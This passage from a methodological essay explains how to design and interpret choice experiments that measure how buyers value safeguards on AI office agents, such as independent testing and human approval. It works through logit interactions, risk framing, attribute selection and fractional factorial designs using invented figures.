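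That verdict assumes the researchers wanted to know about probabilities, but Simonsohn (2017) argues in *Interactions in Logit Regressions* that they often don't. He calls an interaction "mechanical" if it comes only from the shape of the curve, and "conceptual" if one variable really changes the importance of another. For example, a buyer who loves a house's kitchen will probably buy the house anyway, so the closets have little effect on her decision, even though she cares about them just as much. Simonsohn recommends using the coefficient for conceptual questions and the effect on the probability for applied ones. He also cites the econometrician William Greene's objection to averaging the probability effect over all observations, because large positive and negative effects can average out to nearly zero.

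The product term in the utility function, or its dollar value, is the right measure of whether buyers see two safeguards as substitutes. A regulator who wants to know how many more offices would choose tested agents if human approval became mandatory needs choice probabilities, and has to specify the rival products to calculate them.

Political scientists who fit a linear regression to the choices still face the problem, and Simonsohn writes that a linear model only hides it. In one common design, though, the mechanical part cancels out. If the survey draws both agents in each pair with equal probability from the same 24 profiles, and buyers' tastes are additive, the test adds 15.0 points to an agent's chance of selection both with and without approval. This is because agents with approval are ahead of their rivals as often as agents without it are behind, and the curve flattens equally in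 both directions. If 80% of the agents had approval, the test would add 15.6 points with approval and 14.4 without it, so the survey would show a small complementarity even though buyers' tastes are additive.

Epidemiologists face the same choice of scale. *Interpretation of interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) discusses a study in which smoking multiplied the risk of lung cancer by 21.7, asbestos exposure multiplied it by 10.2, and the two together by 43.1. If the risks multiplied, the joint figure would be 221.3, so the interaction is strongly negative on that scale. If the extra risks added up, it would be 30.9, and the observed figure did not differ significantly from that. The researchers wanted to know whether asbestos workers needed special help to stop smoking. The additive scale is the relevant one for that question, and it suggests that quitting prevents about as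 many cancers among exposed people as among others.

Berrington de González and Cox call an interaction removable if some change of scale would make the effects additive. An interaction that reverses an effect is not removable. For the invented buyers, the interaction between the test and human approval is removable if only those two attributes vary, because each safeguard always raises utility. It is not removable once price also varies, because adding the test to both agents can then reverse which one the buyers choose, and no rescaling of utility can undo that reversal.

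### Why safeguards might interact

Two safeguards tend to be substitutes if they prevent the same failures. Suppose the invented buyers care only about costly mistakes, and that preventing all of them would be worth 1.6 units of utility, or $40 a month. They believe that testing prevents half of the mistakes and that human approval independently catches five-eighths of those that would otherwise occur. Testing alone is worth 0.8, and approval alone is worth 1.0. With both, three-sixteenths of the mistakes remain, so the pair is worth thirteen-sixteenths of 1.6, or 1.3. These are the utilities in the example. So if people value each prevented mistake equally, even safeguards that fail independently are substitutes, because the second has fewer mistakes left to prevent.

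The interaction is stronger if the safeguards fail together. If human approval caught every mistake that testing would have prevented, the pair would be worth no more than approval alone, and the interaction would be −0.8. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the techniques add nothing.

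The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends several independent and overlapping layers of defense, and compares them to vaccines, masks and hand-washing. It is often unclear whether the layers are independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that when similar AI models write software, defend it and test it, they share blind spots, so the tester misses the flaws the builder introduces. Buyers who understood this would pay less for an AI-run test of AI-written software than for a test by a tester with different blind spots.

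Other safeguards work only together. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests auditing a sample of the cases in which a human agreed with the system, to catch people who approve everything without looking. Without human approval there is nothing to audit, so the audit's part-worth should be zero alone and positive in combination with approval. The same may be true of testing and approval. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) explains that Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the people overseeing a high-risk system to be able to understand its capacities and limitations. They could use a test report to decide which actions to check most carefully. If buyers expect the person approving the agent's actions to read the report, they may see the two safeguards as complements, which would make the interaction positive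 instead of −0.5. If a survey says only "independent test: yes", respondents have to guess whether anyone will use the results.

### Minimum standards

Interactions can also arise from the way people decide. The utility function in the example is compensatory, meaning that a low enough price can make up for any missing safeguard. But some buyers may refuse to consider an agent that acts without human approval, however cheap it is. *Machine Learning Meets Microeconomics* (2017) describes several such non-compensatory rules, including conjunctive rules, where people accept only options that meet every requirement in a set, and disjunctive rules, where they accept options that meet at least one.

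Let T and H equal 1 when a test and human approval are present, and 0 when they are absent. If a buyer requires both, an agent is acceptable when T × H equals 1. If either is enough, it is acceptable when T + H − T × H equals 1. The product T × H is positive in the first rule, which makes the safeguards look like complements, and is subtracted in the second, which makes them look like substitutes.

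Gilbride and Allenby (2004), in *A Choice Model with Conjunctive, Disjunctive, and Compensatory Screening Rules*, built a two-stage model in which a person first rules out any option that fails their screen, then weighs the remaining options as in an ordinary random utility model. In a conjoint study of cameras, they estimated that 92% of respondents screened on at least one attribute. If people screen cameras this often, researchers should allow for the possibility that they also screen AI agents on safety.

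A requirement about a single attribute can produce an apparent interaction. Suppose 40% of buyers reject every agent without human approval, while the rest have the additive utilities 0.8T + 1.0H, where T is a test and H is human approval. An agent competes with a rival that costs the same and has approval but no test. When the agent also has approval, adding a test raises its share by 19.0 points. When it lacks approval, the test raises its share by only 10.9 points, because 40% of buyers reject the agent either way. Without those buyers, the second figure would be 18.1 points. An analyst fitting a logit with a product term would find that the safeguards were complements, although no buyer who weighs the test values it more when approval is present.

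No discount would persuade a buyer who insists on human approval to do without it, so that buyer has no willingness to pay for it in the ordinary sense. A logit fitted to everyone's choices will still produce a finite dollar estimate. A vendor who relied on that estimate might offer a $25 discount for an agent without approval and find that a large group of customers would not buy that agent at any price. Adding a product term does not fix this, because the logit never predicts a probability of exactly zero.

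### Values, beliefs and differences between people

The −0.5 interaction in the example could come from what buyers want or from what they believe. In the explanation with costly mistakes, buyers value every prevented mistake equally, so the interaction comes entirely from their belief that human approval would catch many of the mistakes that testing prevents. Other buyers might want a person to be in charge for its own sake, and think that a test matters less once somebody is accountable. Their choices would show the same interaction even if they knew exactly how many mistakes each agent would make. A conjoint study of AI in recruitment raises the similar question of whether job seekers value procedure only because it corrects errors.

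A regulator needs to know whether an interaction reflects what buyers believe about the safeguards or what they value, because beliefs can be false. If testing and approval catch different failures, buyers who think the two overlap will pay too little for the pair. Better information should change these buyers' choices, but it should make much less difference if the interaction reflects what buyers value.

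Respondents also infer features that the survey does not mention. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, found that describing a country as a democracy changed people's beliefs about where it was. A buyer who reads that an agent has passed an independent test may infer that the company is careful in general. Part of the test's estimated value would then come from that inference. Adding a published log to the profile might reduce the test's estimated value simply because the log also suggests that the company is careful.

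In *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation*, Aklin, Goplerud and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure such beliefs. One group of respondents completes an ordinary choice experiment in which the researcher randomizes every attribute, including the one that people might infer. Another group sees similar profiles without that attribute and guesses its value instead of choosing between profiles. In their study of mayoral elections, much of the effect of a candidate's race came from what respondents inferred about the candidate's party, while political experience attracted voters mostly for its own sake.

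For the office agents, the inferred attribute could be the number of costly mistakes per year. One group of respondents would guess this number for agents with neither safeguard, one of them or both. The other group would choose between agents with the number stated. If the guesses showed overlap between the safeguards, and the interaction between the test and approval disappeared once the number was fixed, beliefs about mistakes would explain the interaction. Aklin and colleagues warn against just comparing a survey that states an attribute with one that omits it, because the difference mixes the effect of people's inferences with any interaction between the two attributes. Their own method also needs strong assumptions that randomization alone cannot guarantee. Respondents here would also have to believe the stated number.

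Differences between people can also create an apparent interaction, even when no individual's values or beliefs contain one. In Gentzkow's data, people who read the *Washington Post* online were also more likely to read it in print, which made the two editions look like strong complements. This was because some people like news more than others. When he accounted for this, he found that the editions were substitutes. He estimated that closing the website would have added 27,000 print readers a day.

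In a conjoint experiment, the researcher decides which agents have both safeguards, so buyers who care about safety cannot end up seeing more of them. But combining different people's answers can still create an interaction. Suppose half of the buyers value each safeguard at 2.0, the other half don't care about either, and both groups have additive tastes. Against a rival with utility 0, 69% of all buyers choose an agent with one safeguard and 74% choose an agent with both. The second safeguard adds little because nearly all the buyers who care already choose an agent with one. A single logit fitted to these shares gives an interaction of −0.55, slightly larger than the −0.5 in the running example. *Attribute Interactions*, Sawtooth Software's manual for a widely used conjoint program, notes that models with separate part-worths for each person or group can reproduce such patterns without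 any product term. It also advises against adding every possible interaction, since the extra terms can make predictions worse.

Pooling respondents can also hide real interactions. If half the buyers saw two safeguards as complements and the other half saw them as substitutes, the average interaction could be zero. *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments* (2022) therefore estimates average marginal interaction effects (AMIEs) separately for clusters of respondents.

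Researchers also use "interaction" when an attribute matters more to some people than to others, for example when older buyers value the test more. Berrington de González and Cox treat this as a different case, because a researcher can randomly assign a test to an agent but not an age to a buyer. The experiment shows how much the test affects the choices of older and younger buyers, but not whether age causes the difference, which might come from income, occupation or experience with AI.

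## Choosing the attributes and their levels

Respondents know only what a survey tells them about each option. If "independent test: yes" means a certificate to one buyer and weeks of attempted break-ins to another, the test's estimated part-worth averages the values of two different products. A survey that leaves out human approval can't show how approval changes the value of the test. In *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information over the Total Product Life Cycle*, Gebben, a health economist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), says that companies submitting preference studies to the agency often ask which attributes and levels to include.

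### From a decision to a short list

The first step is to state the decision the survey should inform. In *A reporting checklist for discrete choice experiments in health*, Ride, Goranitis and colleagues ask researchers to describe the real choice and who makes it, so that readers can judge whether the survey resembles that choice and whether the right people answered. A vendor deciding whether to pay for an independent test of its office agent needs to survey buyers and include the monthly price as an attribute. A legislator deciding whether to require such tests also needs to survey people who will never buy an agent but may receive emails from one. The legislator's survey would need other attributes, such as who enforces the rule.

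Researchers then gather candidate attributes. *Patterns in attribute selection and development reporting in patient preference studies* covers 28 papers that describe this stage of patient surveys. Twenty-seven of the teams interviewed patients or held group discussions, 21 reviewed the literature and 21 consulted experts. In a survey about AI agents, experts can point out failures that buyers have never seen, and researchers can learn from interviews when buyers don't understand the experts' terms.

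The list of attributes is usually too long at this point. In *Preoperative information needs and preferences of refractive surgery patients*, a study of what people want to know before surgery to correct their eyesight, a literature review produced 10 attributes with 24 levels, and 12 interviews raised this to 11 attributes with 29 levels. Ten experts revised the list, 71 people ranked the attributes by importance, and the researchers kept 7 attributes with 20 levels. *Developing attributes for discrete choice experiments in health* reports that most studies suggest using no more than six or seven attributes, to avoid overburdening respondents, but that the literature is unclear about how many attributes people can manage.

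Asking people to rank safety attributes is a risky way to decide which ones to drop. People may rank human approval low because they assume that every agent asks before it spends money. They also judge each attribute separately, so a ranking can eliminate one of two attributes whose interaction the survey was meant to measure. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether testing and approval are substitutes has to keep both, even if one ranks low.

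Many papers don't explain how they chose which attributes to include. *Patterns in attribute selection* found that only 14 of the 27 papers that used interviews or group discussions explained how the results shaped the choice of attributes, and only 3 of the 21 that used literature reviews did. Without that explanation, readers can't tell whether a safety attribute is missing because respondents didn't care about it or because nobody asked them about it.

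### Turning "safe" into levels

A level should be something that a respondent can picture and that two respondents would picture in the same way. "Safe" fails this test, and it also tells people which answer is the good one. FDA's *E22 General Considerations for Patient Preference Studies*, an international draft guideline from November 2025, advises researchers to define levels factually and avoid describing any of them as good or bad. For the office agents, vague claims might become these attributes:

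| Vague claim | Attribute | Possible levels |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is safe | Serious errors per 1,000 tasks | 1, 5, 10 |
| Humans stay in control | Who approves payments and outgoing email | Nobody, an office employee |
| The agent is well tested | Who tested it before release | Only the developer, an independent laboratory |
| The company is open about problems | What it publishes about serious errors | Nothing, a yearly total, a report on each one |

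The survey must also define a "serious error", for example as one that costs the office more than $500 or sends confidential information to an outsider.

The first attribute in the table is an outcome, while the next two are ways of achieving it. Including both changes what the part-worths mean. For buyers who care only about costly mistakes, the test's part-worth would fall to zero if every profile stated the number of those mistakes. A regulator who can require tests but can't dictate the number of mistakes might therefore leave that number out, or include it and find out separately how much testing reduces it.

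Researchers then try out the wording. The FDA draft distinguishes pretesting, in which a few people think aloud as they answer, from piloting, in which a larger group takes the survey under real conditions. Pretesting shows whether people understand the levels as intended, and piloting also reveals display faults and high dropout rates. *Developing attributes and attribute-levels for a discrete choice experiment*, on health insurance in rural Malawi, describes a 49-person pilot that checked the wording, the translations and whether the levels were appropriate. The pilot also provided first estimates of the part-worths for designing the main survey.

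### Numbers, words and pictures for risk

"Rarely makes serious errors" might mean one error in 50 tasks to one buyer and one in 10,000 to another. A number removes this ambiguity, but only if people understand it. According to *Beyond Fracture Probability*, people consistently find "X out of 100" easier to understand than a percentage, and icon arrays (grids of small figures with the affected ones highlighted) help further. However, *Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph* cites a survey in which people enrolled in Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people on low incomes, understood risks better from bar graphs. It also notes that showing the number of people affected without the total makes a risk seem larger.

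Many researchers combine formats for presenting risk. *Embedding a Choice Experiment in an Online Decision Aid or Tool* found that 13 of 22 online health tools used more than one, most often pairing frequencies with icon arrays. An office-agent survey could show "5 in 1,000 tasks" beside a picture, keep the denominator at 1,000 throughout, and include a question to check that respondents understand.

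"5 serious errors in 1,000 tasks" and "995 tasks in 1,000 without a serious error" describe the same risk, but people may choose differently depending on which they see. *Are patients willing to accept longer travel times to decrease their risk* reports that people take more risks when a survey gives the chance of dying in surgery than when it gives the chance of surviving. In one of the studies it reviews, some participants would have stayed with their local hospital even if the risk of dying there were 100%, so they had probably not understood the question. Researchers can check for framing effects by randomly giving respondents different versions. Quaife and Chiandet (2025) did this for contraceptives in *You've Been Framed*, presenting effectiveness as either success or failure, over either one year or three.

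Very small probabilities are harder to show. In *Measuring the Value of Mortality Risk Reductions in Turkey*, interviewers used a bigger picture, a grid of 10,000 human shapes, to explain reductions of 1 to 8 in 10,000. *Valuation of Mortality Risk Attributable to Climate Change* instead describes reductions of 2 to 5 in 1,000 over ten years, so that respondents didn't have to think about a few chances in 10,000 each year. Dolan and Iadarola (2008), in *Risk communication formats for low probability events*, tried charts that magnified the difference between cancer risks of 38 and 29 in 1,000. Magnification makes the difference visible, but it may also make it look more important than it is.

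Changing the period has a similar drawback because, as Quaife and Chiandet point out, people misjudge how risks accumulate. Suppose an agent makes one serious error in 10,000 tasks and an office gives it 200 tasks a month. The chance of at least one serious error in a year is about 21% (1 − 0.9999²⁴⁰⁰). The per-task rate sounds negligible even though it produces this yearly risk, so a careful survey would give both figures and the number of tasks.

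For some of the worst outcomes people fear from AI, there is no record from which to calculate a frequency. Researchers can still state a probability in the survey, but it would be their own assumption, and respondents may not believe it. In these cases, it is often better to describe the safeguards instead.

### The range of levels and the option to refuse

The levels should cover the values that could realistically occur. The FDA draft advises against extrapolating beyond the levels included. The range of levels also affects which attributes seem to matter.

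Many studies rank attributes by relative importance, which is the utility gap between an attribute's best and worst levels divided by the sum of the gaps for all attributes. In the office-agent survey, the gaps are 1.6 for price, 0.75 for human approval, 0.55 for the test and 0.4 for the log, averaged over agents with and without the other safeguard. Price therefore accounts for 48% of total importance and the test for 17%. If the survey had offered prices of $20, $25 and $30, the gap for price would be 0.4. Its share would fall to 19%, tied with the log for last, and the test's share would rise to 26%.

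The buyers' tastes are the same in both surveys, and on average they would pay $13.75 a month for the test. But in the second survey no two agents differ in price by more than $10, so the analyst could estimate that figure only by extrapolating. To measure willingness to pay for a safeguard, a researcher needs price differences below and above what most people would pay, and usually needs interviews or a pilot to find out roughly how much that is.

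Whether to offer a "neither" option also depends on the decision the study will inform. *Personalized diabetes management* describes a survey in which respondents had to pick one of the therapies, and recommends letting respondents decline every option when the aim is to forecast demand or willingness to pay. If a vendor only wants to know which safeguard its existing customers prefer, a forced choice gives more information per question.

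### Why safety and its cost need separate attributes

If a survey about AI laws has an attribute called "main aim of the law", with the levels "safety" and "innovation", it can show which aim people prefer but not how much of one they would give up for the other. Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country study of AI regulation similarly set safety against innovation within one attribute.

If s is the value of the extra safety and n is the value of the lost innovation, the survey estimates only the difference, s − n. A difference of 0.4 could mean that s is 0.5 and n is 0.1, so people would accept up to five times as much lost innovation for the same safety. It could equally mean that s is 2.0 and n is 1.6, so they would accept only up to 1.25 times as much. Surveying more people would make the estimate of the difference more precise, but it wouldn't help determine s and n separately.

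A vendor could make the same mistake with the office agents by using the levels "no independent test" and "independent test for an extra $20 a month". When there is no human approval, the two levels would have equal utility for the invented buyers. An analyst might conclude that the buyers don't care about testing, when in fact they value it at $20 a month.

The remedy is to give each side of the trade-off its own attribute and unit. A survey about laws could vary the number of serious AI incidents per year and the months by which the law delays new products. If each incident lowered utility by 0.02 and each month of delay lowered it by 0.05 (again invented numbers), people would accept a four-month delay to avoid ten incidents. The survey must then include some laws that lead to both fewer incidents and less delay than others. Some respondents may find these odd, but if fewer incidents always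 came with more delay, the two attributes would be aliased and the original problem would return.

### What respondents read into a profile

A profile with four attributes leaves out many others, and respondents guess at some of them. Dafoe and colleagues call two versions of a survey information equivalent if they differ in what people believe about the attribute of interest but not in what people believe about other features of the scenario. Randomizing the levels does not guarantee information equivalence, because respondents may still infer from a test that the company is careful.

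Whether this matters depends on the decision. Suppose that 0.3 of the test's 0.8 comes from buyers inferring that a company that has its agent tested is careful. A vendor deciding whether to have its agent tested can use the full value of $20 a month, because its customers will make the same inference. A legislator who wants to require tests can't use that figure, because once every company has to have its agents tested, a test no longer shows that a company is careful, and buyers would value it at 0.5, or $12.50 a month.

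The experiments by Dafoe and colleagues suggest that such inferences are common. They asked 3,080 Americans about a country developing nuclear weapons, telling some that it was a democracy and others that it was not. In the basic version, the two groups gave different answers about all ten background features, including the country's wealth, religion and past alliance with the United States. The differences mostly followed real-world patterns, so researchers can often predict them. Asking people to think of the situation in general terms did not reduce the differences. Stating the country's alliances and trade reduced them for those features and closely related ones, but not for religion, race or oil reserves.

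A conjoint profile already states several attributes, which leaves respondents less to guess. Adding the company's record of past incidents to the office-agent profiles would stop buyers from guessing that record, though not from guessing how large or well funded the company is. But adding more and more attributes tires respondents and produces combinations they find implausible. An added detail can also encourage unwanted assumptions. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of setting the nuclear scenario in the Middle East, which would strengthen the link respondents make between democracy and religion.

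Researchers can test for the problem by asking about something the attribute could not have caused. For example, they could show each respondent one agent and ask how many serious incidents the company's products had five years ago. If people who see a tested agent guess lower numbers than people who see an untested one, they are drawing conclusions about the company from the testing.

In the nuclear experiment, the method that worked best gave respondents a reason to think that chance had decided the attribute. The country stayed a democracy or became a dictatorship depending on whether its president survived a shooting. An AI survey could say that a regulator picks half of all new agents by lot for testing, and whether this agent was picked. Respondents could then infer nothing about the company from the fact that an agent was untested, although passing the test would still be evidence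 about the agent. The survey needs to state the odds. In a similar experiment about a lottery for childcare places, some differences in background beliefs remained, possibly because respondents who won inferred that the employer offered more places. The estimate would also apply only to agents that a regulator picks by lot, and buyers may feel differently about tests that companies arrange themselves.

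### What experiments on health AI have included

Health care has the largest reviewed set of choice experiments about AI systems. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of six databases up to March 2026, which found 27 studies containing 28 experiments, all published since 2021. The systems included apps, chatbots and programs for screening, diagnosis and treatment. Sixteen studies surveyed the public, seven surveyed health professionals and five surveyed patients, with one study counted in two groups. Samples ranged from 39 people to more than 2,000. The experiments had between three and eight attributes, most often six.

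Zhang and colleagues sorted the 163 attributes into five domains: performance, usability, cost, ethical concerns and clinical application. Usability had the most attributes, with 60, of which 27 concerned how the system presents information or itself. Performance had 45, of which 28 concerned effectiveness, such as diagnostic accuracy. The reviewers then recorded which attribute mattered most and least in each of 30 contexts, each a combination of a disease and a use. Effectiveness mattered most in 17 contexts, and usability attributes mattered least in 14. In 9 of those 14, the least important attribute concerned presentation. The reviewers conclude that researchers often include attributes that matter little to respondents.

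The first half of this finding is much stronger than the second. If we drew the most and least important attributes in each context at random from the 163, effectiveness would come first in about 5 of the 30 contexts, far fewer than the 17 observed. But usability would come last in about 11, not far from the 14 observed, just because there are so many usability attributes. Four of the 17 contexts also came from a single study, and some usability attributes had narrow ranges. In one Chinese experiment, diagnosis took 0, 15 or 30 minutes while accuracy ran from 60% to 100%, so accuracy had more room to influence choices. The pattern also varied by use. In decision support, where AI advises people who make the decision themselves, usability came first in four of seven contexts.

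Only one of the 163 attributes was classified as safety. It appeared in a survey of 340 American patients about using a smartwatch or phone to screen for an irregular heartbeat, and it mattered least of that survey's attributes. One result is weak evidence about safety in general, especially since the reviewers would count a missed diagnosis under effectiveness even though it endangers the patient. Some studies included human oversight. Australians asked about radiation therapy were willing to pay $79 for AI that assists clinicians instead of acting autonomously, but only $2 for the least valued feature, which concerned the use of their data. In a separate survey of professionals in the field, keeping accuracy at its current level was worth 111 minutes of their time, and having AI assist instead of act autonomously was worth 32 minutes.

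Zhang and colleagues also checked how fully the studies reported their methods, using the 26-item DIRECT checklist by Ride and colleagues. The checklist drew on the views of 45 experts, according to the University of Melbourne's *Publication of the DIRECT checklist*. The studies met 84% of the items on average, and all 27 studies met every item about attributes and levels. However, a paper can meet those items by describing how it found its attributes, without explaining why it kept some and dropped others.

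The largest gap on the checklist was in reporting which effects the design can identify, such as main effects only or interactions as well. Only 10 of the 27 studies reported this. The other 17 may have had sound designs, since the checklist measures reporting and not quality. But when one of them finds no interaction between two attributes, readers can't tell whether people's preferences had none or the design couldn't detect it. Only 14 studies reported whether they had randomized anything in the survey, such as the order of the questions. Only one of the 28 experiments examined whether some respondents answered more consistently than others, so in the rest a difference in consistency could be mistaken for a difference in preferences.

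## Building choice tasks that can reveal interactions

A survey's experimental design consists of the profiles the researcher includes and how the researcher combines them into tasks. Whether the survey can reveal an interaction between two safeguards depends on this design.

The simplest starting point is the full factorial, which contains every possible profile. The office-agent survey has only 24, so a researcher can use them all. But six attributes with three levels each give 3⁶ = 729 profiles and 265,356 different pairs. A model with main effects and two-way interactions has far fewer parameters, 72 in total. Each attribute needs two main-effect parameters, one for each level other than the reference, which makes 12. The six attributes form 15 pairs, and each pair needs 2 × 2 = 4 interaction parameters, which makes 60. Interactions among three or more attributes would add another 656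 parameters, but researchers usually assume these are negligible.

An analyst who also assumes that the 60 two-factor interactions are zero can estimate the 12 main effects from 18 well-chosen profiles. Estimating the interactions as well takes at least 73 profiles, one more than the total of 72 parameters, because only differences in utility matter.

### What a half fraction hides

Suppose a researcher uses only half of the eight combinations of test, human approval and incident log, all at the same price. In effects coding, each attribute is 1 for yes and −1 for no. The researcher keeps the four agents whose log code equals the product of their other two codes. The last column gives the invented buyers' utilities.

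| Independent test | Human approval | Incident log | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (−1) | No (−1) | Yes (1) | 0.4 |
| Yes (1) | No (−1) | No (−1) | 0.8 |
| No (−1) | Yes (1) | No (−1) | 1.0 |
| Yes (1) | Yes (1) | Yes (1) | 0.8 + 1.0 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.7 |

Even if the survey is large enough to recover these utilities exactly, the estimated value of the log is the average for agents with a log minus the average for agents without one:

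(0.4 + 1.7)/2 − (0.8 + 1.0)/2 = 1.05 − 0.90 = 0.15

The log's true part-worth is 0.4. One of the two agents with a log also has both of the other safeguards, so its utility includes the interaction of −0.5, while neither agent without a log has both. The estimate for the log therefore includes half of the interaction and falls to 0.15. The analyst would put willingness to pay for the log at $3.75 a month instead of $10. With the other four agents, the same calculation gives 0.65, or $16.25. Using all eight agents gives the correct value of 0.4.

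The analyst could not detect the error from the results, because the estimated main effects (0.55 for the test, 0.75 for approval and 0.15 for the log) exactly reproduce every difference among the four agents. The error shows up only in agents that the survey left out. Buyers prefer an agent with a test and a log (1.2) to one with human approval alone (1.0), but the estimates give 0.70 and 0.75 respectively, so the analyst would predict the opposite.

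The same thing happens in *Full factorial example*, from an engineering handbook by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It describes a polishing operation with three settings. Across all eight combinations, a deeper cut raises the yield by 6.5 on average. In a half fraction, the estimate is 10 because it includes 3.5 from the interaction between the other two settings. Using such a fraction assumes that the interaction is small compared with the main effect it is mixed with, which the handbook calls "sparsity of effects". This assumption is often reasonable for machinery but poor for safeguards that may prevent the same failures.

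### Which fractions keep effects apart

Statisticians classify fractions by their resolution, which shows which effects are aliased. The half fraction above has resolution III, the lowest useful grade. If a researcher adds a fourth safeguard, such as a cap on spending, and then a fifth, such as an emergency stop, better half fractions become available:

| Safeguards | Profiles used | Resolution | Main effects are aliased with | Two-factor interactions are aliased with |
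|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 of 8 | III | two-factor interactions | main effects |
| 4 | 8 of 16 | IV | three-factor interactions | one another |
| 5 | 16 of 32 | V | four-factor interactions | three-factor interactions |

A resolution IV design separates main effects from two-factor interactions, but it doesn't separate all of those interactions from each other. *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) gives the pattern for four factors, in which each of the six two-factor interactions is aliased with another. With the office agents, the interaction between test and approval would be aliased with the one between log and spending cap, so an estimate of −0.5 could come from either interaction or both. A resolution V design separates all the two-factor interactions, provided that three-attribute interactions are negligible.

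A researcher who cares about only a few interactions doesn't always need a resolution V design. NIST describes a resolution IV design for eight two-level attributes that uses 32 profiles instead of 256. It aliases 15 of the 28 two-factor interactions with one another, but the 13 that involve either of two particular attributes are clear. A researcher who makes the test and human approval those two attributes can estimate how they interact with each other and with each of the other six. The handbook also mentions a 48-profile design for estimating all 28 interactions.

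Manna (2015), in *Optimal two-level choice designs for the main effects and specified interaction effects*, argues that the best designs for estimating every two-factor interaction usually need too many tasks to be practical, and constructs smaller ones for interactions that the researcher names in advance. These smaller designs work well if theory points to a particular pair of safeguards, but they can't reveal an interaction that the researcher didn't anticipate.

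### Why the two profiles should sometimes share a level

The pairing of profiles also matters, because respondents compare profiles within a task. Suppose a researcher includes all four combinations of test and approval but always pairs opposites. Some tasks compare an agent that has both safeguards with one that has neither, and the rest compare an agent that has only approval with one that has only a test. For the invented buyers, the difference in utility is 1.3 in the first kind of task and 0.2 in the second.

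Those two numbers cannot determine three unknowns: the value of the test alone, the value of approval alone and the interaction. A model without an interaction fits them perfectly, with 0.55 for the test and 0.75 for approval. In effects coding, switching both safeguards leaves their product unchanged, since (−1) × (−1) = 1 × 1. The interaction is therefore the same for both agents in every task and cancels out.

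To measure the interaction, researchers need some tasks in which the two agents have the same level of one safeguard but differ on the other. The test adds 0.3 when both agents have human approval and 0.8 when neither does, and the difference between these effects is the interaction. In *Simulated Annealing for Model-Robust Partial Profile Choice Designs in Healthcare Preference Studies*, Mao and Kessels (2026) therefore recommend holding an attribute constant more often if it appears in several interactions.

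This conflicts with a common design rule. Golek (2005), in *Designs for Stated Preference Experiments*, lists minimum overlap of levels among the four usual criteria for a good choice design, along with orthogonality (attributes vary independently), level balance (levels appear equally often) and utility balance (options are about equally attractive). Minimum overlap is sensible for main effects, since a task in which both agents have the test gives no information about the test's average value. Manna proves that opposite pairs built from a suitable set of profiles are optimal for estimating main effects when two-factor interactions may exist, assuming equally attractive options. These pairs keep interactions from biasing the main-effect estimates, but the interactions themselves can't be estimated from them.

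Overlap can also make a long survey easier. In a partial-profile design, each task holds some attributes constant across its options, and the constant attributes change from task to task. Mao and Kessels cite evidence that this design reduced dropout by 30% and made choices 33% more consistent than when every attribute varied.

### Ways to choose the tasks

An orthogonal fraction can be built without guessing what people prefer. But under the logit model, some tasks are much more informative than others. The information in a choice between two options is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability of choosing the first. That product is 0.25 when buyers are evenly split and 0.09 when 90% choose the same agent. The best tasks therefore depend on the part-worths the survey is meant to estimate.

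A D-efficient design uses assumed part-worths to choose tasks that make the estimates as precise as possible overall. Software searches for the design that minimizes the determinant of the variance-covariance matrix, which describes the uncertainty of all the estimates together. Louviere, Street and colleagues (2008), in *Modeling the Choices of Individual Decision-Makers by Combining Efficient Choice Experiment Designs*, contrast this with A-optimality, which minimizes the sum of the variances. They compare two designs by the ratio of the determinants of their information matrices (the inverses of the variance-covariance matrices), raised to the power 1/p, where p is the number of parameters. A design with a relative efficiency of 0.8 needs 25% more respondents for the same overall precision.

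To find such a design, many programs start from random tasks and change one level at a time, keeping each change that improves the criterion. The platform in *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) works this way, for up to six attributes with two to four levels each. Mao and Kessels use simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse design temporarily so that the search doesn't get stuck.

The efficiency score applies only to the model the researcher specified. If that model has no interactions, a design of opposite pairs can score 100% and still contain no information about whether the test and approval overlap. The score also depends on the assumed part-worths. According to *Possible design-induced artifacts associated with designs for discrete choice experiments* (Ribeiro, Carson and colleagues, 2016), designs optimized for one set of values can quickly lose efficiency when the true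 values differ.

Bayesian designs average the criterion over a range of plausible part-worths, often taken from a pilot. They are less efficient than a design based on the correct values, but safer when the values are uncertain. They still need a model, and the usual one assumes that all respondents have the same part-worths, as in *Constructing Bayesian Optimal Designs for Discrete Choice Experiments by Simulated Annealing* (2024).

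Because the right model is uncertain, Mao and Kessels look for a design that does well under several models, with and without interactions. Their example is a survey about which health-care interventions the public would prioritize. Its designers planned for 12 interaction parameters but kept only the interactions of intervention type with disease severity and with the patient's age, because the others were not significant. A design that is optimal for the model with all 12 may not be good for the smaller model.

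Political scientists usually avoid these assumptions by drawing every level at random, as Hainmueller and colleagues propose. Their experiment on presidential candidates had 186,624 possible profiles, and its 311 respondents rated only 3,466. This is enough to estimate average effects because half the candidates had served in the military, regardless of their other attributes. Random draws also let analysts estimate the average component interaction effect, which is how the AMCE of one attribute changes with another. If the office-agent survey draws levels this way, half of the pairs will differ in exactly one of the two main safeguards, and those pairs provide the information about their interaction.

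| Design | What the researcher has to assume | Interactions that the data can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal fraction | Effects aliased with those of interest are negligible | Those that the fraction keeps clear, if tasks overlap |
| D-efficient | One model and one set of part-worths | Those in the model |
| Bayesian D-efficient | One model and a range of part-worths | Those in the model |
| Model-robust | A list of models and a range of part-worths | Those in the listed models |
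| Independent randomization | Nothing about part-worths | Any between levels that can occur together, given enough choices |

For the office agents, randomization is a good default because there are few profiles and no reason to rule any out. A Bayesian design is more attractive for scarce respondents, such as AI developers and regulators, but it must include the interactions of interest from the start.

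### Combinations that make no sense

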